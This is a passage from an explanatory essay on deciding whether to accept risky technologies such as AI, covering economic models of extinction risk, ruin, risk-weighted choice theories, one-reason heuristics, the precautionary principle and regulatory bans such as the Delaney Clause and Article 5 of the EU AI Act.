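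In a simpler version of the model, the risk continues for as long as people use the AI, and a small change in the annual risk can reverse the decision. With γ at 1 and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, Jones finds it best to use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is about a third. With a 2 per cent annual risk, it is best not to use the AI at all.

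Jones chose these risks for illustration and does not claim to know the real ones. His model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people would consider extinction far worse. The limits also depend heavily on how much weight future generations get. Giving them nearly full weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can push it above 90 per cent if AI does, because so many future people would benefit from living longer.

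### Losses that end the game

Ruin differs from other losses because a ruined person can't win anything back. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her stake on each bet and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If she stakes all her money every time, her expected wealth grows by 20 per cent a round. After 20 rounds it is 38 times what she started with, but she has only about a one-in-27,000 chance of having any money left. The average is high because, if she wins all 20 bets, she has more than a million times her starting money.

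She doesn't have to refuse the bet, though. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, the share is a fifth. The danger comes from staking everything, so a gambler who can limit her stake can still trade risk against gain.

Humanity may not be able to limit how much it could lose from some technologies. If a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of irreversible catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 per cent. In 2014 Nassim Taleb and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue for strict precaution with GM crops, on the grounds that any harm could spread through the environment worldwide. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that GM crops carry such a risk, and it assumes that the annual risk never falls. If a 1 per cent risk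 halves every year, the total stays below 2 per cent however long people use the technology.

Expected utility theory can account for ruin by giving it a very low utility that reflects the loss of everything a person could have gained later. The possibility of ruin is therefore a good reason to give a risk heavy weight, but it is not by itself a reason to ignore the technology's benefits.

### Giving the worst outcome extra weight

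Some philosophers reject the rule that each outcome should count in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out an alternative that Lara Buchak defended in 2013. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her formula comes to

Value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) equals p², a 99 per cent chance of the better outcome counts as only 98 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster has about twice its usual weight. Birnbaum's configural weighting similarly gives extra weight to the worst attribute of a vaccine.

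Buchak's theory thus makes it rational to be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. If r is p², a large enough gain can still outweigh any risk short of certain disaster, but some other functions produce a strict veto. The encyclopedia's version requires only that r never falls as p rises, and that r is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1. Suppose r stays at 0 until p exceeds 99 per cent. A technology with a 1 per cent chance of disaster is then worth no more than certain disaster, however good its benefits.

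The formula allows such an abrupt attitude but doesn't show that it is sensible, and Huemer's example of the two robots is as much a problem for this attitude as for any other threshold. Critics also object that people who weight outcomes this way may abandon their own plans halfway through or turn down free information. For example, a person might avoid a free safety report because she expects it to lead her to a choice she now disapproves of.

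### When one reason is enough

A person may also have practical reasons to decide on risk alone. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) reviews research on Take The Best, a lexicographic rule for predicting which of two things scores higher on some measure. The rule starts with the most reliable clue.

One test compared methods for predicting which of two American cities had more homelessness, using six clues such as rent control and unemployment. The researchers used half of 50 cities to set up each method and the other half to test it. Take The Best was more accurate on the second half than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all six clues. It also did better on average across 20 such problems, partly because regression was fitted too closely to chance patterns in the data used to set it up.

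Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved in 2002 that no weighted sum of yes-or-no clues can beat Take The Best when each clue outweighs all the later ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. This condition held in four of the 20 problems. Simsek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, found that such structures were common across 51 real data sets.

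Take The Best also does well when information is scarce, which for eight options means no more than three yes-or-no clues. In most small problems of this kind, it is more accurate than counting the clues in favour of each option. With more clues, counting catches up and can eventually become perfectly accurate, because many weak clues can correct the errors that come from relying on a strong one.

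People seem able to learn when to use such a rule. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants' choices came to match Take The Best more often when it gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time, and matched it less often when a weighted sum gave the correct answer instead.

If danger matters more than all of a technology's benefits combined, comparing technologies on danger first gives the same answer as weighing everything, with less work. It may also be more reliable early in a technology's life, when people know little else about it. But this shortcut stops working once a benefit is large enough to outweigh the danger. The tests also counted every wrong prediction equally, although installing a lethal robot is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one.

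### Precaution under stated conditions

For some new technologies, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcome. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that people may then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without weighing the possible gains, but only under certain conditions. The lack of reliable probabilities is one of three conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. The other two are that decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that people can't invoke every imaginable disaster.

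Gardiner's conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection to broader versions of the precautionary principle. If a government must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, Sunstein argued, it may have to avoid every option, including doing nothing. Banning a GM rice that supplies vitamin A might protect the environment but leave some children blind. Gardiner's principle doesn't require such a ban, because people care a great deal about preventing blindness. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody knows.

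Gardiner's principle avoids the objection partly because it applies to few cases. It requires that people care little about further gains. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a rich society that expects only more consumption from AI comes close to meeting this condition. If AI might also cure cancer, the condition fails, and the society has to weigh the cures against the danger.

### Vetoes in law and regulation

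Governments sometimes write rules that exclude a product or activity because of its risk, without asking how useful it is in each case. The table compares four such rules.

| Rule | What it excludes | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause, United States | Food additives that cause cancer in people or animals | Pesticide residues; animal drugs that leave no detectable residue in food | Law since 1958, narrowed in 1996 |
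| "Unacceptable" region, Britain | Broadly, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | "Exceptional reasons" for keeping the activity | Regulator's guidance, not a statute |
| Pesticide cut-offs, European Union | Substances with certain hazards, such as causing cancer or disrupting hormones | Negligible exposure, for some hazards; approval for up to five years against a serious danger to crops | Law, applied since 2011 |
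| Article 5 of the AI Act, European Union | Certain uses of AI, such as recognising workers' emotions | For emotion recognition, medical or safety reasons | Law, applied since February 2025 |

The Delaney Clause comes closest to a veto on any chance of harm, and it has had the results Huemer would predict. In 1987 a federal court considered two cosmetic dyes under a matching clause for colour additives. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The court ruled that the agency still could not approve them. Congress blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 and removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, but the clause still has force. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the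 agency said that the mechanism does not occur in humans. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive instead sets a threshold above which it treats risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. Below the threshold, it expects companies to weigh cost against safety. Risk can still accumulate under a yearly limit. A worker exposed to a one-in-1,000 chance of death every year for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of dying from it. Since limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die, the regulator has a separate guideline for large accidents. It considers the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if the accident is expected more than once every 5,000 years.

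The EU's pesticide cut-offs depend mainly on the harm a substance can cause, not on how likely that harm is at the dose people receive. The exception for negligible exposure takes likelihood into account, but it does not cover substances known or presumed to cause heritable genetic damage. The exception for serious danger to crops lets a benefit override some of the cut-offs for a limited time, when farmers have no other way to control the danger.

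A company that wants to monitor its workers' emotions can't escape Article 5 of the EU AI Act by showing that monitoring would double output, so for the company the rule works as a veto. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that lawmakers made a trade-off when they wrote the rule. Lawmakers balanced the threat to workers' rights against the purposes of the technology, and allowed emotion recognition where it protects health or safety.

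A veto rule can be sensible even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems understate the danger to avoid regulation. If regulators weighed benefits case by case, companies could exaggerate those too. A flat ban leaves less to argue about, but it also excludes some uses that would have been worth the risk. It doesn't remove judgement entirely, because some of the bans in Article 5 apply only if a system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

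The public seems less inclined to ban AI systems than EU lawmakers are. Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems. On average, participants saw a moderate risk in all of them, including those the Act prohibits. They wanted governments to regulate every system but largely opposed bans. Some may still have personal dealbreakers, since a person can refuse to use a system without wanting it banned for everyone.
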